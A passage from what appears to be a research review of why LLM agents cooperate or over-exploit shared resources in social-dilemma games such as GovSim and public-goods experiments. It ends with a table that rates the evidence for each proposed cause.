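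Reasoning does not necessarily weaken concern for fairness. Zhang and colleagues found that features related to fairness in Llama-3.1-8B were mostly among those more active during multi-step reasoning problems, while features related to self-interest appeared both inside and outside that group. But the model chose its allocation without first writing out any reasoning, so the finding does not show how longer deliberation would affect the choice.

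Agents can also reason well individually and still produce a bad result for the group. In the orchard, Claude's agents decided that saving apples was pointless if the others would take them. This was sensible for each agent, but acting on it helped empty the orchard. Better arithmetic may let agents work out an unknown limit, but they also need a way to agree on it and trust one another to keep to it.

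### Missing stakes and lasting relationships

People in most experiments earn real money, whereas a model gains nothing it can use afterwards. An agent with nothing at stake might largely ignore the payoffs and give the same amount whatever the risk. In the collective-risk game, four of the five models each gave roughly the same amount at every positive risk.

The selfish prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* only partly tests whether the lack of stakes affects how agents behave, because it changed the agent's stated goal without giving the agent anything to gain or lose. The lack of stakes also cannot explain why models gave such different amounts in SILICA's public-goods game, since none of them had real money at risk.

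If stakes explain the difference, people who play for hypothetical points should behave more like agents than people who play for money under the same instructions. Researchers could also compare how agents behave when points have no further use and when they can exchange points for something they need later in a longer task.

Villagers who share a forest expect to live alongside one another after an experiment ends, and may behave better because of it. Most agents never meet again, but many students in laboratory experiments are anonymous strangers too. Relationships are therefore more likely to explain why villagers differ from students than why students differ from agents.

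Playing repeatedly with the same partners was not enough to sustain cooperation in Guo and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax*. The agents could carry notes from one game to the next, but many learned to leave the cleaning to others. They could not talk to or punish one another, so they had few ways to use their repeated encounters to encourage cooperation. To isolate the effect of keeping the same partners, researchers would need to give all agents the same amount of memory but keep some groups together and change the partners in others. If the fixed groups cooperated more, keeping the same partners would be a likely cause.

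### Which causes fit which findings

Weak forecasting is the best-supported explanation for why older models emptied the lake in GovSim, but it does not explain why agents that understand regrowth also exhaust an orchard. A default towards sharing explains why agents give when it lowers their own payoff more convincingly than memory of familiar games does, because it can also explain giving in unfamiliar games. It is less clear why agents' contributions often do not decline over time as people's do. Contributions can decline in groups made up of copies of one model, so having identical members is at most part of the reason.

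| Finding | Proposed cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Older models empty GovSim's lake | Weak forecasting | Experimentally supported: stating the limit helps, though the prompt may also encourage moral reasoning |
| Claude stops protecting an orchard among other models | Expecting others to take what it leaves | Experimentally supported that other models change its behaviour; the reason comes from its notes |
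| Agents pay when there is no risk | A default towards sharing | Experimentally supported: a selfish goal mostly removes the payments |
| Models have this default | Post-training | Conjecture |
| Some agents defect in a last round without any incentive | Memorised experiments | Supported by altered payoffs in a few small models |
| Many small models do not reduce their contributions | Groups of identical copies | Conjecture: no direct test with mixed groups |
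| More reasoning leads to free-riding or defection | Finding the selfish move | Experimentally supported within one model in the prisoner's dilemma; mostly comparisons between models elsewhere |
| Agents respond less to payoffs than people do | Missing stakes | Conjecture |
| Agents cooperate less than people who know one another | Missing relationships | Conjecture |
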